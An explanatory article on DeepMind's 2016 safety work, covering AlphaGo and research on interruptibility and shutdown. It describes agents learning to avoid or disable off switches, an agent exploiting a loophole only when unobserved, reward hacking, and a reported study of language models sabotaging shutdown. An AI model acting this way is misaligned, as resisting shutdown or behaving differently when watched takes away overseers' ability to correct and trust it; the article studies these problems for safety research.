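# DeepMind's safety research in 2016, the year of AlphaGo

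## DeepMind and AlphaGo in March 2016

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. It became famous in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. That year its researchers helped write a mathematical paper on learning systems that do not learn to resist interruption, and the company hired several people to work on the safety of advanced AI. It also faced criticism for its use of patient records and negotiated privately with Google over who would control its most powerful systems. The Go match is relevant to all of this because it publicly showed a program playing better than the experts who tried to judge its moves.

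### Founding and sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. According to a TIME profile of Legg, they aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the range of mental tasks that people can, and to use it on humanity's problems.

Legg had worried about such systems for years. In a 2011 interview on the blogging site LessWrong, he gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028, and he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When the interviewer asked about AI built badly, Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could do much in advance, because he thought abstract analysis of AGI's dangers would be very shaky until people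 had a concrete understanding of AGI.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. DeepMind needed money and computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 on the terms and turned down a higher offer from Facebook, according to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, describes a deal that let DeepMind remain a separate entity while using Google's cash and computers. 9to5Google's summary of the article mentions a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and was to give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The source for the contract was an unnamed person familiar with the transaction. The founders also reportedly secured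 a promise that Google would not put their technology to military use. A first safety board, in 2015, failed.

### Reinforcement learning

AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives rewards.

Suppose a cleaning robot in a corridor can roll one step left or right at a time. A scrap of paper worth 1 point is one step to its left, and a heap of dust worth 10 points is three steps to its right. A trial ends when the robot picks up either. The robot is the agent, each roll is an action, and the points, which its designers set, are the reward. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action, for instance "roll left half the time". The *value* of a position is the total future reward the agent can expect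 from there, with later rewards counted for less. If each step of delay takes off a tenth, the dust is worth 10 points from one step away, 9 from two and 8.1 from three, so going right is better than going left, which is worth 1. If each step took off seven-tenths, the dust would be worth only 0.9 from the starting point, and going left would be better.

The robot starts with none of these numbers. It moves at random until it reaches the dust, which raises its estimate for the position just before. Over later trials, the higher estimate spreads back one step at a time to the start, and the policy shifts towards the actions with higher estimates. The designers choose the reward but don't tell the robot to go right. Training finds the behaviour that earns the reward, which may be one the designers never considered.

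### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever seals off more territory wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo in the journal Nature in January 2016. The paper put Go at about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, so a program that tried every line of play would face roughly 250^150 sequences, compared with 35^80 in chess. AlphaGo reduced the search with neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers (weights) that training tunes until the outputs are good. A policy network picked out a few promising moves so that the program could ignore the rest, and a value network evaluated positions without playing them out to the end.

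The team first trained the policy network on human games. They took about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on an online Go server, and adjusted the network to make the human's actual move more probable. On positions it had never seen, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. To play games out quickly, the team also built a much cruder policy that was right only 24.2% of the time but needed 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

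Predicting people is a different goal from winning, so the next stage was reinforcement learning. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero throughout the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After each game the program changed the weights ρ according to

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s, and z is the final result. With z = +1 the rule makes every move of the game more likely in future, and with z = −1 less likely. Any one game rewards some bad moves and punishes some good ones, but over many games the errors average out. One day of this on 50 graphics processors, about 1.3 million games, produced a network that beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest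 open-source Go program.

The team trained the value network last. It estimates v(s), the average result z from position s when the improved policy plays both sides. Values range from −1 to +1, so 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. The team first trained the network on complete human games, but successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

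During a game, a *tree search* tied these parts together. Thousands of times per move, AlphaGo ran a simulation through a branching record of possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, it followed the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability from the policy network and N the number of earlier visits.
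2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, it asked the policy network for probabilities of the moves from there.
3. It judged that position twice, with the value network and by playing the game out with the fast, crude policy, and averaged the two results.
4. It passed the average back up the branch and updated every Q and N on the way.

At the end of its search, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often. Because of the bonus term, the search looks early at moves people favour, and it returns to a move with a tiny P only if the few simulations that reach it give good results. The network that imitated people was a better source of P than the self-taught network, even though the self-taught network was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

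AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat the single-machine version 77% of the time. In October 2015, this larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won the formal match 5–0, though Fan Hui won two of five faster informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and experts had thought this was at least a decade away.

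### The match with Lee Sedol

Fan Hui was ranked 633rd in the world by one count, while Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles. Lee played a newer, similarly designed version of AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) recorded the games as they happened. AlphaGo won the first three, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, for a final score of 4–1.

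AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, in a spot where professionals would not play it. Google later put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis said his team had not been confident near the end of the game because the professional commentators kept changing their minds.

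In 2023, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that AlphaGo had rated the move as unlikely but plausible, then found through search that it was very good. He said the program had not copied the move from human games.

A professional with the power to veto bad moves would quite possibly have vetoed move 37 and made AlphaGo weaker. In Go the final score settles such disputes, but a supervisor has to decide before the score is in. While the third game was still under way, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about advanced AI, argued that if an expert prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the expert has misjudged. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, pointed out that AlphaGo plays to win by any margin, so it doesn't need the visible lead in territory that people look for, and a professional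 who is already losing may think the board is even.

Lee won the fourth game. His 78th move, a stone in the middle of the board, was one that AlphaGo had given a 1-in-10,000 chance of a human playing. It impressed the commentators, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quoted Hassabis's explanation that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". By then AlphaGo had played four moves based on a false estimate. It did not recover and eventually resigned.

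An operator watching that number for signs of trouble would have had no warning when it was needed, because the number came from the same network that had misjudged the board and was not an independent check. Expert opinion was less reliable than the program's own confidence at move 37 but more reliable after move 78, and observers had no way at the time to know which to trust. Yudkowsky conceded that game four had partly invalidated his post and now described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs". The fifth game left the same doubt, as Hassabis wrote that an early move by AlphaGo looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

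Two moves in five games are weak evidence about supervision in general. AlphaGo was also an easy case in one respect, because it probably had no model of people, as Yudkowsky noted, and it had no reason to hide its strength. It was hard to supervise only because it was better at Go than humans.

### Two readings of the match

Some researchers took the result as a warning about speed. On the day AlphaGo won the match, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that AI methods were "progressing much faster than expected", which made the long-term outcome a more urgent question. Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, reports Russell's view that keeping powerful systems under human control would require an entirely new research discipline. Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Lee were five months apart, and contrasted this with AI researcher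 Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about AGI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on rules for judging positions that people had written by hand. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, Nielsen (2016) observed that Deep Blue's technology proved useful for little besides chess. AlphaGo's networks learned by general-purpose methods, and Nielsen expected those methods to have far-reaching consequences.

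Others doubted that the achievement showed much about intelligence in general. Before the match, the psychologist Gary Marcus had argued in Business Insider's *Google's Go win was a massive step forward for AI* that a win over Lee would show only that the program was extremely good at Go. In Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016), Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the victory relatively narrow. He expected machines to overtake people at any well-defined task, but stressed that somebody has to be able to specify the goal clearly and precisely.

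Go meets that condition unusually well. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, each move has exactly one result, and the game ends with a winner. A computer can therefore simulate it perfectly, which let DeepMind generate 30 million separate games just to train the value network. A hospital cannot test a treatment 30 million times. In 2018, when DeepMind had a more general successor called AlphaZero, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos still told Quanta Magazine that games are "a very, very unusual thing".

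The two camps disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Russell did not claim that AlphaGo was close to AGI, and Hassabis wrote after the match that AGI was still a long way off. The main disagreement was over how well AlphaGo's methods would work on problems without a simulator or a clear score. The clear score also matters for safety. Winning at Go was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, so they never had to deal with a reward that only roughly matched their intention.

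Netimperative reported that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, congratulated the team that week and asked whether they could do it without first training on human games. DeepMind later did so with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and became stronger than its predecessors.

Looking back in 2023, Legg told Patel that AlphaGo "changed some people's minds" and that DeepMind had perhaps sped up progress a bit, though he thought much of it would have come before long anyway. He could not say whether the company had done more on balance for safety or for capabilities. Hassabis claimed much more for AlphaGo in his retrospective of March 2026, which dates the start of the modern era of AI to the match and does not mention safety. But he had led the project and was writing for its anniversary, so he had every reason to think the match important. His examples of AlphaGo's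 influence are more useful than that claim. The most direct descendant he names is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements in a formal language. A computer can check every step of such a proof and so, as in Go, determine for certain whether an attempt has succeeded. He adds that Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, now uses some of AlphaGo's techniques to reason about text, images and sound, where there is usually no way to check success with such certainty.

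## Safe interruptibility and its limits

In June 2016, three months after the match in Seoul, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, presented *Safely Interruptible Agents* at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The paper deals with a side effect of supervision, in which an agent that people keep stopping may learn the wrong thing from the interruptions.

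"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry in a box, for a reward of 1. The reward for carrying is higher because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, and the robot earns nothing. Going out therefore earns an average of 0.5 per job, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay in. The designers set the right rewards, but the interruptions became part of the task the robot was learning. In the same way, a robot that expects reward from something its operators keep interrupting could learn to disable the stop button.

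Press coverage focused mostly on the "big red button". Business Insider's headline, *Google has developed a 'big red button'*, made it sound like an invention, though the article explained that the aim was to keep agents from learning to prevent human control. Newsweek suggested that the paper's methods could one day save humanity from "an AI apocalypse". Orseau and Armstrong had used the phrase "big red button" in their abstract, but El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the description misleading because the technical challenge is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid a kill switch, not installing one.

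### What counts as an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's observations and rewards alone. During an interruption they replace its policy, so that it looks as if the agent had decided to behave differently for a while. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- *I*, a function of everything that has happened so far, gives the times to interrupt, for example when the robot nears a cliff or an operator sends a signal.
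- *θ* is an upper bound on the probability that the interruption takes effect.
- *π*^INT is the policy that the operators impose, such as "stop moving".

If π is the agent's own policy and h the history so far, the interruptible policy chooses action a with probability

INT^θ(π)(a|h) = θ·I(h)·π^INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h)

Suppose that I is 1, θ is 0.9, the imposed policy is to stop and the robot's own policy is to drive on. The robot then stops with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. So θ is the probability that the button works when someone presses it, regardless of how often people press it.

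Safe interruptibility is the property that repeated interruptions do not, in the long run, change what the agent learns to do when nobody interrupts it. To put this in symbols, take the situation the agent has reached at time t. Let V*_t be the value of the best possible policy from there, and V^π_t the value of the agent's own policy from there, both on the assumption that the interruptions have ended. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π^INT, there is some sequence of θ_t approaching 1 for which

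V*_t − V^π_t → 0

with probability 1. In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to go to zero, which allows the agent occasional lapses as long as they become rare enough.

θ has to stay below 1 because the agent needs to explore. If the button always worked at the edge of the cliff, the agent would never find out what its other actions do there. It has to approach 1 because operators want a button that works. Orseau and Armstrong show that an agent can have both. Let it pick a random action with probability ε = c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and set θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m actions available, each action then gets a free random try on that visit with probability at least cc′/(mn). These chances add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

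Another schedule that works, θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends only on the time t. With c′ = 1, an agent on this schedule would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

### An agent that learns to stay away

Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 8 that an agent that maximizes its reward with interruptions counted in is not always safely interruptible. Their counterexample has two states and a discount of 0.5, so each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

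In the first state, action a earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions the best plan is always to take a, which is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the same plan is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

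and even this is generous, because it ignores every interruption after the second step. Taking b forever in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent therefore takes the dull option and never enters the state where anyone could interrupt it. Measured against the best uninterrupted plan, it falls short by 0.2 at every step. That gap never shrinks, so the agent fails even the weaker version of the definition. Lowering θ would help only for a while, since θ has to approach 1.

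### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. After each step, which earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one. Q-learning uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

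where γ is the discount and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In the two-state example, the agent takes a in the first state, earns 1 and moves to the second. Q-learning adds half the value of the *best* action there, which is a, so its estimate settles at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If an operator then forces b, the agent correctly records that b earned 0, and its estimate for a stays the same. Sarsa instead adds half the value of the action the agent takes next, which is nearly always the forced b as θ approaches 1. Since b earns 0 and what follows is worth at most 2 before halving, b is worth at most 1, and Sarsa's estimate for entering the second state falls to 1.5 or less. Staying in the first state is worth 1.8, so the Sarsa agent stays there.

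Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version, Safe Sarsa, changes one term. The action a′ is now drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent carries it out. The update then no longer depends on interruptions, and the estimates converge to the same values as they would without them.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted stretches from the agent's experience is also likely to introduce a bias, although it seems easier.

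### An idealised agent

These proofs assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a result for much more capable agents. An obvious candidate was AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the world, and plans the best course of action given its beliefs. But its plans are optimal only relative to that prior, and without extra exploration it may never discover that its beliefs are wrong. AIXI does not reliably approach the best policy even on average, so it can't meet the definition of safe interruptibility.

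They turned instead to an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. This agent has a fixed list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. It occasionally takes a burst of random actions instead, and these bursts grow longer over time. Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent, which allowed θ to rise as 1 − 1/log t. The original design would have required 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still have ignored about 38% of button presses after a million steps.

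"Safely Interruptible Agents" proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible, in the weaker sense, in every computable deterministic environment. The paper offered this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result shows that great capability does not by itself make an agent resist. But real systems cannot run this agent, and the proof does not cover environments that involve chance.

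### What the theorems assume

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function, but people often stop a machine because its reward function is wrong. Suppose the designers forgot to penalise the warehouse robot for crushing boxes. An operator could prevent the damage by stopping the robot at every box, but a safely interruptible robot would still plan to crush the next one, because it is designed not to learn from interruptions.

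Endless exploration is also a demanding requirement, because a robot that keeps trying every action at the edge of a cliff will soon fall off. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa avoid this problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. The theorem about the idealised agent drops that assumption, but it compares the agent with the best policy only from the situation the agent has already reached. An agent that has irreparably damaged itself can therefore still meet the theorem's standard if it does as well as possible in its damaged state.

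All the guarantees hold only in the limit. They put no bound on how long the bias from interruptions lasts, so an agent could spend any finite amount of time avoiding its operators and still satisfy the definition.

### Wanting to keep the button

A safely interruptible agent plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It therefore has no reason to stop people from using the interruption button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and would not give up any reward to repair it if it broke.

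In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had asked for more than interruptibility. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, and they want it to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report the damage. Armstrong and Yudkowsky were co-authors, and Yudkowsky later described interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility in a wiki article titled "Interruptibility".

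Soares and colleagues examined Armstrong's earlier idea of *utility indifference*, which compensates an agent for being stoppable. In their model the agent acts, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It maximises U_N, its normal goal, if nobody presses, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does. U_S rewards shutting down, and f is a correction that depends on the agent's first action a₁:

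f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The correction compensates the agent so that it expects the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The agent therefore will not give up any reward to change the odds of a press, and it does shut down when told to. However, it behaves as if nobody will press the button, and it can exploit the compensation.

Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Only watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected amount without a press is 10, and the agent receives the same amount as compensation after tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the agent builds it. Such an agent also wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of value to make the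 machines it builds obey the same button. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still wide open.

Safe interruptibility does not compensate an agent for being interrupted, so the agent gains nothing by pressing its own button. But like methods that do compensate the agent, it leaves the agent indifferent to interruption, with no reason to keep the button working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the agent a reason to keep its off switch by making it unsure what people want.

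In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. If the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's value and blocks it only when it is harmful, proposing it is worth half of 10, or 5. The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone and letting the human decide, because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is harmful.

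The robot's motive to leave its off switch alone disappears once it is certain what the human wants, and can reverse if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also note that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide. They call their paper complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's, since theirs concerns when the best policy lets people turn the agent off, while the other concerns whether doing so spoils the agent's learning. Only the off-switch game gives the agent a reason to protect the switch, but it covers a single decision and leaves out learning over time.

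### More than one agent

Agents can also learn from interruptions to other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never touches the controls. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Both cars earn more reward by arriving sooner, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, and Adam can no longer brake when there is snow on the road. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own would not be enough to prevent this.

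The original definition compares an agent with its best policy, but with several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that agents keep exploring and that, given the current state, estimates and actions, θ does not affect how they update those estimates. Q-learning meets this condition if every agent sees all the others' actions.

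Safe interruptibility fails if agents learning together see only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with two agents that each earn 1 when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. Suppose interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. As interruptions become more reliable, the first agent earns less and less for choosing 0, because the second agent is forced to choose 1 more often, which the first can't observe. The remedy is to signal every agent when any of them is interrupted, so that all of them can discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong had warned about this kind of deletion, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it introduces no bias in their model. They left neural networks to future work.

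### Testing agents with an off switch

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues including Orseau and Legg, tested neural-network agents in small grid environments. In one, an agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing a point for every step. One tile in the corridor stops it half the time and holds it there until the trial ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

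Leike and colleagues trained two agents. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to make the detour and press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the 2016 theory predicted. But this required a small change to the code so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption had forced on it instead of the one it had proposed, and a programmer could easily miss that detail and lose the guarantee.

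Rainbow's indifference hurt its performance in another test, where the agent could drink whisky for 5 extra points but then moved at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank it, because Q-learning estimates each position's value as if the agent could still follow its best plan. With Sarsa's update rule, Rainbow learned to walk around the whisky.

Leike and colleagues attributed the results to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or can learn about a different one, as Q-learning can. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this isn't the deciding factor. A form of Sarsa that draws the next action from its own policy, much like the 2016 repair, still learns about the policy it is following, yet in theory it ignores interruptions as Q-learning does. In Langlois and Everitt's version of the off-switch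 test, this form of Sarsa usually left the button alone, though its behavior fluctuated within individual runs.

Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise its total reward, could easily be made safe. The rule that improved AlphaGo's policy network through self-play is one of these methods. When Langlois and Everitt tested another policy-search method, an evolution strategy that tries variations of a policy and keeps what scores well, it learned to disable the off switch.

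In another of their tests, a real task and a simulation of it both contained a loophole that gave extra reward. Before an agent could act in the real task, a supervisor checked its behavior in the simulation and stopped it if it used the loophole. Q-learning used the loophole in both, and the supervisor caught it repeatedly. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy used the loophole in the real task but not in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here, although it received far less reward, because its failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

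*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The 2016 theorems do not apply to today's language-model agents. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite table of states that the agent revisits forever, but language models are neural networks that rarely encounter the same situation twice. Developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning that relies largely on policy-search methods, a case the 2016 paper left open.

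## The safety group and its first research

On 25 November 2016, five months after Orseau and Armstrong presented their paper, Business Insider India's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016) reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group. The article drew on LinkedIn and other sources, and said it was unclear when the group had formed. DeepMind did not immediately comment. A month later, Bensinger's *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) also reported that Krakovna and Leike had joined the company's "safety team".

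### When the group began

Legg puts the start earlier, telling Patel in 2023 that DeepMind made its first safety hire in "2013 or so". The man, whom Legg did not name, had already published on AGI safety. He agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that dropping all his capabilities work (making AI systems able to do more) would hurt his career.

In the same answer, Legg said that DeepMind "always had an AGI safety group". DeepMind was founded in 2010, so for its first three years the group can hardly have been more than Legg and anyone who helped him on the side. Legg was also speaking from memory, ten years later, when asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities.

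Leike's account suggests that DeepMind had little of a safety team before 2016. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that the technical safety team was "very small" when he applied and that DeepMind was just building it up. All three founders interviewed him. Some safety research at DeepMind predated the new recruits, since Orseau had already co-written the interruptibility paper there. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* also describes weekly meetings and monthly seminars on technical safety between the institute's researchers and DeepMind's. DeepMind most likely had one part-time safety researcher from about 2013 and a real team only in 2016.

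Legg led this work. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, which reprints part of a January 2017 Business Insider profile, reports that DeepMind had around 400 staff and that Legg spent much of his time on hiring and on deciding where the company should focus next. The head of safety therefore also helped to steer the capabilities research. Legg told TIME that he often asked job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and about its risks, to see how they reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers". The safety group's size is less clear, as Leike told Wiblin only that "we don't have that many people yet".

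### The three recruits

Leike's background was in theory. He wrote his doctorate on AIXI and related agents under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, then spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard, where she studied how to interpret machine learning systems. She had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Boston organisation was concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In the institute's short first-person profile, *Victoria Krakovna*, she says that many of her assumptions about general AI are likely to be wrong because it doesn't exist yet, and that her work could be very important or "absolutely useless".

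Ortega had a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to sequences of decisions. His work overlapped with Leike's. In 2010 he and Daniel Braun had proposed using Thompson sampling in very general environments, and Leike proved new results about it in 2016.

### Leike's theory papers

One of Leike's 2016 papers dealt with AIXI's lack of exploration. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step in a room with a closed door. It assigns a 10% probability to the next room giving 1 per step, and a 90% probability to the door opening onto a pit where it will never get any reward again. The expected reward from opening the door is 0.1 per step, so a robot that maximises expected reward never opens it and never learns what is behind it.

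Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that gambles on its beliefs instead of averaging them. Orseau and Hutter were co-authors. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It picks one possible environment at random, with a probability equal to its current belief in that environment.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment until nearly all the discounted reward it could see from the start of the round has gone by. If each step of delay takes off a tenth and "nearly all" means 95%, this takes 29 steps.
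3. It updates its beliefs and picks again.

In each round, the robot in the example has a 10% chance of picking the environment with the good room and opening the door. After 44 rounds, the chance that it still hasn't looked is below 1%. Leike and his co-authors proved that for every environment μ in the agent's list, including environments that involve chance,

E[V*_μ − V^π_μ] → 0

so the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value disappears over time.

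If the pit is real, the robot falls in and the theorem still holds, just as Orseau and Armstrong's could hold for a damaged agent. The paper's limit on how much reward the agent loses as it learns depends on the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The paper won the best student paper award at UAI, where Orseau and Armstrong presented theirs. It examines how well an agent learns to collect reward but does not address whether the reward is the right one.

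*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) is about several agents learning about each other. Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that does mathematical work on AI safety. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule will learn to predict another if it gives the other's actual policy some probability from the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. But an agent's best response to the policies it considers is often outside that set, so two such agents fail to anticipate each other.

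Suppose two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. If each expects the other to cooperate until some date or until betrayed, and to defect from then on, the best response is a policy of the same kind. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

The paper's solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask which of its outputs is more likely and then produce the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, with equal odds. Using this oracle, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built a set that contains every computable policy and the best responses to them. They also showed that agents using Thompson sampling end up close to an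 equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own policy.

They called these results "purely theoretical". An extended version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), acknowledges that the original did not give a fully correct statement or proof of a solution to the problem as game theorists had posed it, and provides both.

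### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) took a much more practical approach. Researchers at Google Brain, then a separate AI group within Google, wrote it with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. Nobody at DeepMind was an author, though the paper thanks Legg, Orseau and Krakovna for detailed feedback. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

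The paper is about accidents, in which a system produces harmful results that its designers did not intend. It illustrates five problems with an office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask the owner about every object.
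- **Safe exploration:** it should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

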